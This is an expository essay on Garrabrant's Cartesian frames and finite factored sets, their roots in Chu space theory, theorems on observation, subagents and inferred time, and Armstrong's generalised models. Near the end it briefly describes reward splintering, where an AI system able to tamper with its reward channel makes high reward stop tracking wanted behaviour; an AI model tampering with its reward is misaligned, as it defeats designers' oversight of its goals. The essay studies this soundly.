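Category theory enters with the arrows. An arrow from $C = (A, E, \cdot)$ to $D = (B, F, \star)$ is a pair of functions in opposite directions, $g: A \to B$ and $h: F \to E$, such that

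$$a \cdot h(f) = g(a) \star f \quad \text{for all } a \in A,\ f \in F.$$

Garrabrant describes the pair as an interface through which the agent of $C$ can interact with the environment of $D$. The agent's choice $a$ is sent forward to $D$, the environment's state $f$ is sent back to $C$, and both frames give the same world. He interprets an arrow from $C$ to $D$ as meaning that $D$'s agent is at least as strong as $C$'s. An agent can be stronger in this sense by having more options or by facing fewer environments. The second case includes deleting a column of $C$, since there is an arrow from $C$ to the resulting frame.

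For example, there is an arrow from $C_1$ to $C_2$ that maps each option and each weather state to itself, but there is no arrow from $C_2$ to $C_1$. The condition implies that the row $g(a)$ contains only worlds that appear in row $a$. An arrow from $C_2$ to $C_1$ would therefore have to send $u \leftrightarrow r$, whose row contains $ur$ and $ns$, to a row of $C_1$ with no other worlds, and $C_1$ has no such row.

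The same remark shows that ensurable sets carry over. If row $a$ lies inside $S$, then row $g(a)$ does too, so $D$'s agent can ensure anything that $C$'s agent can. Controllable sets carry over for the same reason, but observable sets do not. For example, the frame whose only row is $u$ has an arrow to $C_1$, which has an arrow to $C_2$. The agent of the one-row frame observes rain, the agent of $C_1$ doesn't, and the agent of $C_2$ does.

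Logicians studied what such arrows preserve long before Cartesian frames were introduced. Johan van Benthem's *Information Transfer across Chu Spaces* identifies exactly which first-order statements about two-valued Chu spaces they preserve. According to de Paiva and Pratt's *Preface* (2006), these are, up to equivalence, the statements that use only one kind of quantifier over rows and only the other kind over columns. "Some row lies inside $S$ in every column" has this form, but observability doesn't, because its definition begins "for every two rows there is a row" and so uses both kinds over rows.

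### What the operations mean for agents

The dual $C^*$ swaps agent and environment, which transposes the matrix and reverses all arrows. Every theorem about options therefore has a dual theorem about environments. The swap is strange in terms of agency, because it exchanges rows, which usually represent free choices, with columns, which often represent the agent's uncertainty.

In the sum $C \oplus D$, the agent chooses which of the two frames to play and then picks a row in it. The environment needs a reply to either choice, so a column of the sum is a pair of columns, one from $C$ and one from $D$. The sum is the coproduct, which is the product with all arrows reversed. Its agent is the weakest one that is at least as strong as both original agents. In *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* (2020), Garrabrant claimed that the sum's agent controls exactly what at least one of the original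 agents controls. Ramana Kumar answered with a counterexample. A simpler one uses an agent who can only take the umbrella and another who can only leave it. Neither controls anything, but the agent of their sum can choose between the two frames and so controls whether there is an umbrella.

In the product $C \mathbin{\&} D$, the environment chooses the frame. The agent needs a plan for both cases, so each row of the product is a pair of rows, one from each frame. For example, in one frame it rains and the agent chooses whether to carry an umbrella, and in another the sun shines and the agent has the same choice. Each frame has two rows and one column. Their product has four rows and two columns, and is exactly $C_2$.

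The tensor $C \otimes D$ describes two agents working as a team, who can together bring about whatever their joint choices allow. A row is again a pair $(a, b)$. The columns are the arrows from $C$ to $D^*$. Each one is a pair of functions $(g, h)$ in which $g(a)$ is the environment that $D$'s agent faces when its teammate chooses $a$, and $h(b)$ is the environment that $C$'s agent faces when its teammate chooses $b$. The matching condition

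$$a \cdot h(b) = b \star g(a)$$

ensures that the two teammates end up in the same world.

These operations make it possible to define control in terms of arrows. Let $1_S$ be the frame with a single row that contains every world in $S$. An arrow from $1_S$ to $C$ picks out a row of $C$ that lies inside $S$, so there is such an arrow exactly when $C$'s agent can ensure $S$. *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* calls $S$ controllable if there is an arrow to $C$ from the sum of $1_S$ and the corresponding frame for worlds outside $S$. An arrow out of a sum is the same as a pair of arrows, one from each part, by the universal property of the coproduct, so the new definition agrees with the old one. The proof is categorical, but the fact it proves is hardly more than the original definition.

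### Eight definitions of observability

The strongest result with categorical content is Garrabrant's proof that his eight definitions of observation are equivalent. Each defines what it means for an agent to observe which part of a finite partition $\{S_1, \dots, S_n\}$ the world falls into. "Rain or sun" is such a partition of the umbrella worlds. The proof treats two frames as the same if they become isomorphic once duplicate rows and columns are deleted. This relation is called biextensional equivalence and written $\simeq$.

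Two of the definitions only extend the definition about conditional policies from sets to partitions. The other six form three pairs, each with a general version and one that constructs the required frames explicitly.

The additive definition requires $C \simeq C_1 \mathbin{\&} \dots \mathbin{\&} C_n$, where every world in the frame $C_i$ belongs to $S_i$. In the umbrella case, the factors are the rainy and sunny frames, whose product is $C_2$. The agent who sees rain is then an agent with a guarantee that it is raining.

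The multiplicative definition requires $C \simeq C_1 \otimes \dots \otimes C_n$, where the agent of each $C_i$ is powerless outside $S_i$. This means that its choice makes no difference in any column that leads outside $S_i$. In the umbrella case the two factors are

$$\begin{array}{c|ccc} & r & us & ns \\ \hline r \to u & ur & us & ns \\ r \to n & nr & us & ns \end{array} \qquad\qquad \begin{array}{c|ccc} & s & ur & nr \\ \hline s \to u & us & ur & nr \\ s \to n & ns & ur & nr \end{array}$$

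The agent on the left decides only what happens in the rain and treats the sunny decision as part of the environment. The agent on the right does the reverse. Their four pairs of choices are the four policies of $C_2$. The matching condition forces the worlds in each column to be either all rainy or all sunny, so only two columns remain, and the tensor is $C_2$ again.

In the remaining two definitions, the agent gains control of the weather and then returns it to the environment. While the agent of $C_2$ has control, it can pick any of the four worlds. After returning control, it can still fit its umbrella to the weather, so the result is $C_2$ again. The agent of $C_1$ can also pick any of the four worlds while it controls the weather, so it too ends up with $C_2$. It can then do more than it could in $C_1$, so it did not observe the weather in $C_1$.

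Garrabrant links the additive and multiplicative definitions to a dispute in decision theory. An updateful agent that sees rain discards all worlds without rain and makes the best choice for the rest. An updateless agent keeps all the worlds, and when it sees rain, it acts as the part of itself whose choices matter only when it rains. The two definitions of observation correspond to these two pictures. The theorem shows that the definitions are equivalent, so the dispute must concern cases where the agent does not fully observe in this sense.

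An example shows what such a case looks like. Suppose Ana's neighbour lends her an umbrella on rainy days, but only if he correctly expects her to help in his garden on sunny ones. Ana can see the weather perfectly well. Her only decision is whether to help when the sun shines, so her frame has two rows:

$$\begin{array}{c|cc} & \text{rain} & \text{sun} \\ \hline \text{help} & \text{umbrella} & \text{garden done} \\ \text{refuse} & \text{no umbrella} & \text{garden not done} \end{array}$$

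Apart from the names of the worlds, this is $C_1$. No row combines the umbrella with refusing to help, so Ana does not observe the weather under any of the eight definitions. On a sunny day, an updateful Ana ignores the rainy worlds and refuses if she dislikes gardening, while an updateless Ana may help for the sake of the umbrella. The theorem does not determine which of them is right. Garrabrant prefers the multiplicative picture because it handles approximate observation better. In that picture, an agent can have a very small effect on the worlds where it doesn't make an observation, whereas the additive picture has no obvious way to represent approximate cases.

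Category theory contributed the vocabulary of this theorem. Someone working only with matrices could have thought of the product, since it just requires a plan for each case. The columns of the tensor are much harder to guess, and Garrabrant found them already defined in the theory of Chu spaces.

The proof is mostly manual work. To show that two frames are equivalent, Garrabrant writes down functions between their rows and columns and checks the matching condition. For the multiplicative definition, he lists every arrow that could be a column of the tensor. A short algebraic argument would have been possible if $\otimes$ distributed over $\&$, as multiplication of numbers distributes over addition, but in general it doesn't. Readers also found that one step relied on a claimed isomorphism between frames with different numbers of rows, and that the multiplicative definitions needed an exception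 for agents with no options. The theorem holds with that step repaired and the exception added.

### Old mathematics and a new reading

Garrabrant states in the introduction that Cartesian frames are exactly Chu spaces, and he never claimed to have invented the mathematical object. He gave it a new name because he interprets it in terms of agency, which raises different mathematical questions. He valued this perspective more than the mathematical structure.

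The standard theory of Chu spaces already included the category, its dual, its sums, products and tensors, the removal of duplicate rows and columns, and the connection to linear logic (a logic that treats assumptions as resources that a proof uses up). De Paiva and Pratt trace the construction to Michael Barr's work in the 1970s, which used it to produce many examples of a certain kind of monoidal category. Interpretations close to Garrabrant's had also appeared before. Yves Lafont and Thomas Streicher connected Chu spaces with games in 1991 and proposed calling the category GAME. In 1995 Vaughan Pratt suggested that the rows could stand for the body, the columns for the mind and the matrix for their interaction.

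Garrabrant's own contributions are the theory of observation and control, and a theory of subagents. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) presents the theory of subagents to philosophers. An additive subagent faces the same environment with fewer options, like a driver who has ruled out the country road. A multiplicative subagent is a member of a team, and its teammates' choices are part of its environment. The paper proves a decomposition theorem, in which every subagent arises when the larger agent first commits to some of its options and then splits into a team that includes the subagent. The proof consists of deleting the rows that the team never uses and checking that what remains fits the definitions.

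The general definition of a subagent uses arrows. Let $\bot$ be the frame with a single column in which the agent picks the world. $C$ is a subagent of $D$ if every arrow from $C$ to $\bot$ can be written as an arrow from $C$ to $D$ followed by one from $D$ to $\bot$. This categorical definition shortens the proof that a subagent of a subagent is a subagent to one line. If $C_0$ is a subagent of $C_1$ and $C_1$ is a subagent of $C_2$, then every arrow from $C_0$ to $\bot$ passes through $C_1$, and the part from $C_1$ to $\bot$ passes through $C_2$.

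Still, Garrabrant and colleagues work with matrices in the main text and leave the categorical framework to an appendix. Their list of future work includes developing that framework into an independent foundation, to see how far it would simplify proofs and help with philosophical problems, so in 2021 they considered the benefit of the categorical tools an open question.

### Can so general a language be about agents?

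Chu spaces can represent a wide range of mathematical structures. Pratt (1998), in *Universal topology*, states three embedding results, two of which are most relevant here. Structures defined by a relation between $n$ elements embed fully in the category of Chu spaces whose entries can take $2^n$ values. Every small category (one whose arrows form a set) also embeds fully in a category of Chu spaces whose entries are the small category's arrows. "Fully" means that the arrows between two objects correspond one-to-one to the arrows between their matrices. Pratt (1995), in *The Stone Gamut*, reports that sixteen possible values for the entries are enough to represent groups, rings, fields, graphs and categories.

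For example, addition in a group is a relation between three elements, "$x + y = z$", so eight possible values for each matrix entry are enough. The post *chu are you* calculates the matrices. The two-element group needs 41 columns, and the four-element Klein group needs 1,045.

The construction for small categories is simpler. The rows for an object $X$ are the arrows into $X$, the columns are the arrows out of $X$, and the entry for $a$ and $b$ is the composite $b \circ a$. An arrow $f: X \to Y$ sends the row $a$ to $f \circ a$ and the column $b$ of $Y$ back to $b \circ f$. The matching condition then says

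$$(b \circ f) \circ a = b \circ (f \circ a),$$

which is just associativity. In the message *The notion of Chu space*, Pratt found this result even more surprising than the one about relations.

This generality is a problem for the hope of a common language. Any theory whose agents form a small category has a full embedding in Chu spaces, whatever its content, so the embedding is no evidence that Cartesian frames capture what the theory is about. The embedding also changes the meaning of the entries. They become arrows of the original category, so "the agent can ensure $S$" becomes a statement about composites of arrows instead of what an agent can bring about. A useful translation has to send outcomes to outcomes and options to options, and Pratt's theorem doesn't provide one.

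Frames can still yield specific results about agents despite their generality. Tables of numbers are just as general, and game theorists get specific theorems from them by adding players who care about the numbers. Garrabrant likewise adds definitions of control, observation and subagency. The theorem that observable and controllable sets never overlap holds for every matrix, but we learn something about agents from it when the rows are real choices and the columns are real circumstances. The part of the theory that is specific to agents therefore comes from these definitions, and a theorist has to justify them by showing that they fit actual agents.

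### Uptake

Garrabrant hoped that Cartesian frames would support "normal science", Thomas Kuhn's term for routine work on problems within an accepted framework. Some follow-up work appeared. Ramana Kumar formalised the theory in HOL, a proof assistant. This was valuable because the first proofs contained slips, and HOL checks every step by computer. *Chu are you* explained the underlying mathematics to the same online community, mostly from Pratt's lecture notes, and announced a further post on topics including Cartesian frames. Andrew Critch's work on the boundaries of living systems and organisations describes something close to a frame extended over time, with the agent divided into a boundary and an interior. He borrowed the separation of agent from environment but defined it with probabilities and did not use the operations on Chu spaces.

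This is respectable for a series of posts, but it falls well short of normal science. The problems that Garrabrant and colleagues listed in 2021, such as adding probabilities over environments and finding well-behaved families of subagents, would have suited a community doing normal science. Garrabrant himself turned to finite factored sets, and a separate attempt connected frames to generalised models.

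Cartesian frames earn grade 2 on the four-grade scale. The category and its basic operations restate known facts about Chu spaces, but the additive and multiplicative definitions do capture observation in categorical terms. The theorem about observable and controllable sets and the decomposition theorem get no grade because they can be proved with matrices alone. Every theorem about Chu spaces, including van Benthem's, also holds for frames. This could support grade 3, but the map between the two formalisms only renames the rows and columns, and the consequence of van Benthem's theorem for ensurable sets can be proved directly in one line.

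## From Cartesian frames to finite factored sets

The function in a Cartesian frame is defined on a product, $A \times E$, because every option of the agent can be paired with every state of the environment. One can therefore change either while holding the other fixed. Garrabrant came to regard this as an assumption that needed analysis. He tells Daniel Filan in the podcast interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* that he wanted to describe a product by the extra conditions it meets, much as a function is a relation with extra conditions. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) builds a theory of independence and time on this idea, without using functors or arrows between factored sets.

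### Factors and histories

A partition of a set $S$ divides it into non-empty parts that don't overlap. We can think of a partition as a question about the elements of $S$, with one part for each answer. A finite factored set is a pair $F = (S, B)$, where $S$ is a finite set and $B$ is a set of partitions of $S$, called factors, each with at least two parts. Every way of choosing one answer to each factor's question must pick out exactly one element of $S$.

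The driver's four worlds can be factored into "which road?" and "how heavy is the traffic?". They can also be factored into "which road?" and "is it either the motorway with heavy traffic or the back road with light traffic?", although nobody would naturally ask the latter question. A factorization is thus a choice about which variables are basic. Rohin Shah, who summarised the theory in his Alignment Newsletter, gives an example where the condition fails. His set contains six things to eat or drink, and the questions are what letter each starts with and whether it is hot. Lasagna and lava cake are both hot and start with L, so the two answers don't always determine the item.

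The history of a partition $X$, written $h(X)$, is the smallest set of factors whose answers settle the answer to $X$. The other basic definitions compare histories:

$$X \perp Y \iff h(X) \cap h(Y) = \varnothing, \qquad X \le Y \iff h(X) \subseteq h(Y).$$

$X$ and $Y$ are orthogonal if no factor is relevant to both. $X$ is before $Y$ if every factor relevant to $X$ is also relevant to $Y$, and strictly before $Y$ if, in addition, some factor is relevant to $Y$ but not to $X$.

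Garrabrant's lecture slides in *Finite Factored Sets* illustrate these definitions with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step depending on their neighbours. The factors are the cells of the initial board, and the history of a cell at step $t$ is the square of initial cells at most $t$ places away in each direction. One cell is strictly before another exactly when it is at an earlier step and close enough to influence the other in the steps between. Two cells are orthogonal when their squares of initial cells don't overlap. So the definition of "before" agrees with ordinary time here, although it doesn't refer to steps.

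It also follows that a coarse description of something is never later than a detailed one, since whatever determines the detailed description also determines the coarse one. Garrabrant hopes to use this to remove some loops from decision theory. For example, a chess player's forecast of a game's outcome influences her move, and the move influences the outcome, so the outcome can seem to influence itself. If we model the forecast as a coarse version of the outcome, the forecast can come before the move and the move before the outcome, with no loop.

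Evidence complicates histories. Suppose we toss two coins and learn that they match. The coins were independent before, but now each determines the other, so their histories must overlap. The conditional history $h(X \mid E)$ of $X$ given evidence $E$ is therefore the smallest set $H$ of factors such that, within $E$, the answers to $H$ settle $X$, and such that combining the answers to $H$ from one element of $E$ with all the other answers from another element of $E$ always gives an element of $E$.

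In the coin example, $H$ can't consist of the first coin alone. Taking the first coin from heads–heads and the second from tails–tails gives heads–tails, where the coins don't match, so the conditional history of each coin contains both coins. $X$ and $Y$ are orthogonal given $E$ if their conditional histories are disjoint, and orthogonal given a partition $Z$, written $X \perp Y \mid Z$, if they are orthogonal given every part of $Z$.

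### The fundamental theorem

A probability distribution on a factored set is one that makes the factors independent, so that the probability of an element is the product of the probabilities of its answers. The fundamental theorem states that $X \perp Y \mid Z$ holds if and only if, for every such distribution $P$ and all parts $x$, $y$ and $z$ of the three partitions,

$$P(x \cap z)\, P(y \cap z) = P(x \cap y \cap z)\, P(z).$$

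This equation is conditional independence, so the theorem connects whether sets of factors overlap with a fact about probabilities. The word "every" is essential. If two coins are fair, the result of the first is independent of whether they match. But these two questions are not orthogonal, because the first coin belongs to both histories, and biasing the second coin removes the independence.

To prove the theorem, Garrabrant turns events into polynomials. He introduces a variable for each part of each factor and defines

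$$Q_E = \sum_{s \in E}\ \prod_{b \in B} [s]_b,$$

where $[s]_b$ is the part of $b$ that contains $s$. Replacing each variable by the probability of its part gives $P(E)$. For two coins with variables $h, t$ and $h', t'$, the polynomial of the whole set is $(h + t)(h' + t')$. The polynomial of "the coins match" is $hh' + tt'$, which can't be factored. In general, the irreducible factors of $Q_E$ show which of the factors in $B$ become entangled when we learn $E$.

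Suppose $X$ and $Y$ are orthogonal given $z$. We can split the factors in $B$ into those in $h(X \mid z)$ and the rest. Because $z$ survives recombination, its polynomial splits in the same way into a product $pq$. Restricting to $x$ changes only $p$, say to $p_x$, and restricting to $y$ changes only $q$, say to $q_y$. Hence

$$Q_{x \cap z}\, Q_{y \cap z} = (p_x q)(p q_y) = (p_x q_y)(p q) = Q_{x \cap y \cap z}\, Q_z,$$

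and substituting probabilities gives conditional independence.

For the converse, suppose conditional independence holds in every distribution. Then the difference between the two sides of the last equation is zero whenever the variables are positive probabilities. Garrabrant shows by rescaling that the difference is zero for all positive numbers. It is therefore the zero polynomial, so $Q_z$ divides $Q_{x \cap z}\, Q_{y \cap z}$ for all $x$ and $y$.

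Now suppose the conditional histories of $X$ and $Y$ shared a factor $b$. Exactly one irreducible factor $p$ of $Q_z$ contains the variables of $b$. Polynomials factor uniquely, as whole numbers do, so if $p$ failed to divide $Q_{x \cap z}$ for some $x$ and $Q_{y \cap z}$ for some $y$, it could not divide the product of those two polynomials. Therefore $p$ must divide $Q_{x \cap z}$ for every $x$ or $Q_{y \cap z}$ for every $y$. Say it divides every $Q_{x \cap z}$. Then within $z$ the answer to $X$ doesn't depend on any of the factors in $p$, including $b$, which contradicts the assumption that $b$ is in $h(X \mid z)$.

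The argument needs unique factorization and careful bookkeeping, but no category theory. It also uses finiteness. Garrabrant conjectures that the theorem still holds for infinite sets with finitely many factors, but expects it to fail if there are infinitely many.

This theorem sometimes makes it possible to infer temporal order from data. Let $X$ and $Y$ be two bits and let $V$ be the question of whether they match. Suppose $X$ is orthogonal to $V$, and $V$ is not constant. The bits $Y$ and $V$ together determine $X$, so $h(X) \subseteq h(Y) \cup h(V)$. Since $h(X)$ and $h(V)$ are disjoint, $h(X) \subseteq h(Y)$. The same argument with $X$ and $V$ exchanged gives $h(V) \subseteq h(Y)$. But $h(V)$ is non-empty and disjoint from $h(X)$, so $h(X)$ is a proper subset of $h(Y)$, and $X$ is strictly before $Y$.

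In Pearl's theory, one can't infer a direction from the variables $X$ and $Y$ alone, whether or not they are independent. Garrabrant infers one by also considering a third variable, $V$, that $X$ and $Y$ determine. This inference relies on an assumption that can fail, namely that an observed independence is not a coincidence. If all four combinations of the bits $X$ and $Y$ are equally likely, every two of $X$, $Y$ and $V$ are independent, but no factored set makes all these pairs orthogonal. Garrabrant lists this as a major obstacle to applying the theory to probabilities over logical sentences, where such distributions are likely to be common.

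### Garrabrant's dictionary

Garrabrant discusses how frames relate to factored sets in two paragraphs near the end of the 2021 paper. They are in a part he calls much more speculative than the rest, and he proves nothing there.

Garrabrant starts from the notion of a model of a set $W$, which is a finite factored set $F = (S, B)$ with a function $f: S \to W$. If $F$ has two factors, $S$ is in effect a product of two sets, and $f$ assigns a world to each pair. Garrabrant describes this as a Cartesian frame over $W$ that doesn't specify which factor is the agent and which is the environment.

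The correspondence needs a small correction for frames with a single row or column, because a factor must have at least two parts. For example, the model of $\bot$, the frame with one column in which the agent picks the world, has only one factor. Frames that differ only in duplicate rows and columns can therefore have models with different numbers of factors.

Forgetting the roles does more damage to the categorical structure. A frame and its dual, which swaps agent and environment, become the same model. An arrow between frames sends options forward and environments back, so without the roles the two directions can't be distinguished. The dictionary translates frames but not arrows, so it isn't a functor.

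Garrabrant says that when one frame is a multiplicative subagent of another, meaning that its agent is a member of the other agent's team, one can construct a model with three factors: the subagent, the rest of the team, and the environment. The whole team corresponds to the first two factors together.

In the interview with Filan, Garrabrant also translates his general definition of a subagent. In frames, $C$ is a subagent of $D$ if every arrow from $C$ to $\bot$ factors through $D$. Garrabrant reads $\bot$ as the world, so every route from $C$ to the world passes through $D$. In a factored set, $C$, $D$ and $W$ are all partitions, and he replaces the definition by

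$$C \perp W \mid D,$$

or "$D$ screens off $C$ from the world". His example is a team that affects the world only through an official channel. Once we know the team's output $D$, its internal discussions $C$ tell us nothing more about the world.

Unlike the original, this condition is symmetric in $C$ and $W$. If the team's output screens off the discussions from the world, it also screens off the world from the discussions. Someone who cared only about the discussions would then have to call the outside world a subagent of the team. Garrabrant said that "maybe there's something lossy there". Filan suggested restoring the asymmetry by restricting which partitions count as agents, but Garrabrant saw no good reason to, because he was trying to avoid deciding what counts as an agent.

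Additive subagents, which have fewer options in the same environment, suggest another loss. The umbrella carrier who can't see the weather is an additive subagent of the one who can, since she has two of the other's four policies. Deleting policies restricts $S$ to a subset, but the screening-off condition compares partitions of one fixed set, so it doesn't apply directly to this pair of agents, although the definition with arrows does.

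### Carrying the umbrella agent across

Observation is a better test of the dictionary, because both theories define it precisely. In a factored set, let $A$ be a partition that represents the agent's choice, and let $W$ be a partition that represents everything the agent cares about. Garrabrant says that $A$ observes an event $E$ if

$$A \perp \{E, S \setminus E\} \quad\text{and}\quad A \perp W \mid S \setminus E.$$

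So the agent's choice doesn't affect whether $E$ happens, and when $E$ doesn't happen, the choice doesn't affect anything the agent cares about. The agent can therefore safely assume that $E$ holds.

To observe a whole partition $X = \{x_0, \dots, x_{n-1}\}$, the agent has to split into parts that each observe one event. The definition requires $A \perp X$ and partitions $A_0, \dots, A_{n-1}$ that together amount to $A$, such that

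$$A_i \perp W \mid S \setminus x_i \quad \text{for each } i.$$

The agent who sees the weather before deciding about the umbrella observes the weather in the sense used in the theory of frames. The dictionary turns her frame into a model with two factors, policy, which has four possible values, and weather, which has two. The set $S$ has eight elements, each a pair of a policy and a kind of weather, and $f$ sends each pair to the resulting world.

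The natural way to split her policy is into "what I do if it rains" and "what I do if the sun shines". But with only two factors, both parts have the same history, namely the single factor policy. We can also split the policy itself, and use the three factors "choice if rain", "choice if sun" and weather. The set $S$ and the function $f$ stay exactly the same. The histories are:

| | Factors: policy, weather | Factors: choice if rain, choice if sun, weather |
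|---|---|---|
| Whole policy | policy | choice if rain, choice if sun |
| Weather | weather | weather |
| What I do if it rains, given sun | policy | choice if rain |
| The world, given sun | policy | choice if sun |
| What I do if the sun shines, given rain | policy | choice if sun |
| The world, given rain | policy | choice if rain |

The policy is orthogonal to the weather in both models. The definition of observation also requires the rainy choice to be orthogonal to the world given sun. This condition fails in the two-factor model, because both histories consist of the policy factor. It holds in the three-factor model, because the histories are disjoint. The sunny choice is likewise orthogonal to the world given rain in the three-factor model, so the agent observes the weather there.

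No other way of splitting the policy would work in the two-factor model. The rainy part must not vary with the policy when the sun shines, because the policy factor already belongs to the history of the world given sun. Since the rainy part is part of the policy, it can't depend on the weather either, so it is constant. The sunny part is constant for the same reason, so the two parts together can't distinguish one policy from another.

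The dictionary therefore doesn't automatically translate observation. In a frame, the matrix entries determine what the agent observes, but in a factored set this also depends on how one factors the policy, and the two-factor translation doesn't factor it. A theorist who applied the dictionary mechanically would wrongly conclude that an agent with a perfect view of the weather can't observe it.

A systematic repair uses Garrabrant's theorem on the eight definitions of observation. By this theorem, an agent that observes a partition is, up to duplicate rows and columns, a product of agents with one choice for each part. We make each of these choices a factor, leaving out any with a single option, and add the environment as another factor. The choice for part $i$ makes no difference outside that part, so its history is disjoint from the history of the world outside that part. The environment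 alone determines which part we are in, so the agent's choice is orthogonal to the partition. Every finite frame whose agent observes a partition therefore has a model where the agent also observes it in the new sense. We need the frame theory to find the factors, but we can then check the result directly from the definitions.

Some theorems about frames become part of the definition of observability in factored sets. For example, one has to prove for frames that an agent can't affect whether an observable event happens, while the definition in factored sets requires this directly, as $A \perp X$.

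### Predictors and counterfactuals

Two thought experiments show why the definition needs both conditions. In transparent Newcomb, which Garrabrant takes from Gary Drescher, the agent can see whether a large box is full before deciding whether to take only that box or a small one as well. A predictor filled the large box only if it expected the agent to take just that box on seeing it full. The agent sees the box accurately, but her choice affects whether it is full. Her choice is therefore in the history of the event $E$ that the box is full, and $A \perp \{E, S \setminus E\}$ fails. She can't safely assume that the box is full, because an agent who would take both boxes on seeing it full finds it empty.

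In Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a coin and asks the agent for money if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the predictor pays her a larger sum, but only if it expects that she would have paid on tails. The agent has no influence on the coin, so her choice is orthogonal to the event "tails". But her disposition to pay still determines whether she gets the larger sum on heads, which violates $A \perp W \mid S \setminus E$. An agent who assumes tails ignores this effect of her choice, even though she cares about it.

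Ana is in the same position. Her neighbour lends her an umbrella on rainy days only if he expects her to help him on sunny ones. The weather replaces the coin, and her choice to help or refuse determines what happens in the rain as well as in the sun. She doesn't observe the weather in either the frame or the two-factor model, so the two theories agree about her without any extra work. Factoring her choice can't change this, because a set of two options has no factorization into smaller factors.

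Factored sets also help settle when a counterfactual has a definite meaning, which frames leave open. Given two elements $s$ and $t$ and a set of factors, Garrabrant's chimera function returns the element that agrees with $s$ on those factors and with $t$ on the rest. He treats this as a way of changing some facts while holding the others fixed. The operation works for factors, but not for every partition.

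In the three-factor model, "If I had chosen to carry the umbrella in the rain" is clear because it changes exactly one factor. "If I had carried the umbrella" is ambiguous for an agent who carries it only in the rain and finds herself in the sun without it, because it could mean that it rained or that she had a different policy. Garrabrant calls a partition *counterfactable* if it contains as much information as all the factors in its history together. "Was the umbrella carried?" has all three factors in its history but only two answers, so it isn't counterfactable.

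He also defines a weaker, relative version. A partition $X$ is counterfactable relative to $W$ if, once we know the answer to $X$, the remaining details of its history are orthogonal to $W$. The counterfactual is good enough for someone who cares only whether the agent's hands are full, since how the umbrella came to be there makes no difference to that, but it isn't good enough for someone who also cares about the weather.

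### Time, and the missing theorem

Garrabrant hoped to recover time from the pattern of entries in a frame. He later judged that factored sets capture a meaningful notion of time and that Cartesian frames mostly fail to. He doesn't argue for this at length, but his dictionary suggests a reason. With two factors there are only four possible histories: neither factor, the agent alone, the environment alone, or both. Neither the agent's choice nor the environment comes before the other, and all variables that depend on both have the same history. A two-factor model can therefore represent at most two stages, the inputs and their results.

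Two stages are still enough to represent whether the umbrella agent can see the weather. If she can, then whether she carries the umbrella depends on both her policy and the weather, so the weather is strictly before the carrying. If she can't, the weather isn't in the history of the carrying, and neither comes before the other. With three or more factors, longer chains are possible, as in the Game of Life.

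However, a better theory of time has made agency harder to define. Garrabrant told Filan that he was more confused about how to define agents in factored sets than he had been before. He used to think of agency as a kind of time travel, in which the future affects the past through the agent's predictions, but a sound theory of time does not allow this. He had what he called a vague hope that conditional histories might provide several notions of time, and that an agent might be something whose internal order of events differs from the physical one.

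He also hoped to port much of the theory of frames to factored sets, but neither the 2021 paper nor the interview contains a theorem about frames that he obtained from factored sets, or the reverse. None of the fifteen posts under LessWrong's *Finite Factored Sets* tag has a title that mentions such a theorem, although one is a later post by Garrabrant on counterfactability. The slides list a "Cartesian Frames Successor" only among applications, future work and speculation. The introduction to the *Finite Factored Sets* sequence promises later writing on embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. In his summary of the sequence, Rohin Shah noted that this application, which had motivated the theory, remained to be done.

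Follow-up work has instead strengthened the connection with causal inference. In 2021 Garrabrant didn't know whether any algorithm could decide if a given order in time follows from given facts about orthogonality. Matthias Mayer's bachelor's thesis, which he presented in *A reformulation of Finite Factored Sets*, shows that inference is decidable in his version of the theory. Mayer replaces partitions and factorizations with functions and Cartesian products, which are more familiar to most mathematicians. He also finds counterparts of Pearl's causal structures and proposes extending the unconditional theory to infinite sets.

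Factored space models take the idea further and offer an alternative to causal graphs, which have trouble when some variables determine others. Suppose $A'$ is an exact copy of $A$, and $B$ depends on both $A$ and chance. Once we know either copy, the other gives no more information about $B$, so a graph that shows every independence can't have an edge between $B$ and either copy. But then $B$ is disconnected from both, and the graph wrongly implies that $B$ is independent of them.

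In a factored space, $A$ and $A'$ have the same history, so there is no need to ask which copy $B$ depends on. The central theorem of this later theory again states that a structural notion of independence coincides with statistical independence in every distribution that factorises over the space. It generalises the classical result about d-separation, the rule for reading conditional independence off a causal graph. This is useful for studying agents that copy or simulate one another, because those situations involve many variables that determine each other.

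The step from frames to factored sets gets grade 2. Garrabrant found counterparts for agents, teams, subagents and observation. However, the counterpart for subagents may lose information, and the one for observation requires a further choice of factors. The fundamental theorem and its generalisation get no grade because their proofs don't need categories.

Garrabrant's move is awkward for the categorical programme, because he went from a theory with many arrows to one with none, and proved the fundamental theorem in the second. Category theory may still have helped him find a definition. He valued the condition about arrows to $\bot$ for its simplicity, though its meaning was opaque, and translated it into "$D$ screens off $C$ from the world". But anyone who knows conditional independence can understand the translated condition, and nobody has yet used the translation to prove anything about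 subagents.

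## A functor from generalised models to Cartesian frames

Garrabrant's dictionary translates frames into factored sets but leaves out the arrows between frames. In February 2021 Stuart Armstrong, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published a construction that includes them. It is an explicit functor from part of his own formalism, generalised models, to Cartesian frames.

### Concepts that stop fitting the world

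Armstrong designed generalised models to study how an agent's concepts and values carry over when its model of the world changes. An AI system may learn a goal in terms of concepts that later stop dividing up the world clearly, which Armstrong calls model splintering. Armstrong's slides *“Generalised” models* give the example of someone who sorts objects into "bleggs" and "rubes" by features that usually go together, and then meets a red, furred egg that contains vanadium. Rewards can splinter too. A high reward usually indicates the behaviour the designers wanted, but it stops being a reliable sign of that behaviour once the system can tamper with the reward channel.

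In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong describes a system's growing capability as a change, presumably an improvement, in its world model. He expects things to go badly wrong if the world model changes while the goals keep their original naive definition.

He therefore wanted a formalism that could express the old model, the new model and the transition between them. Turing machines and set theory can already do this, but he also wanted models to be easy to write down and transitions to be easy to understand.

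### Features, environments and weights

Armstrong's *Generalised models as a category* defines a generalised model as a triple $(F, \mathcal{E}, Q)$. $F$ is a set of features, each with a name and a set of possible values, such as "room temperature" with the positive numbers. A world is any selection of feature values, so a feature can have several values in a world, or none, as when the room doesn't exist and has no temperature. $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of worlds the model covers, which Armstrong calls environments, and $Q$ gives them probabilities, or more generally weights that need not add to 1. An earlier version, *Technical model refinement formalism* (2020), used the same three components.

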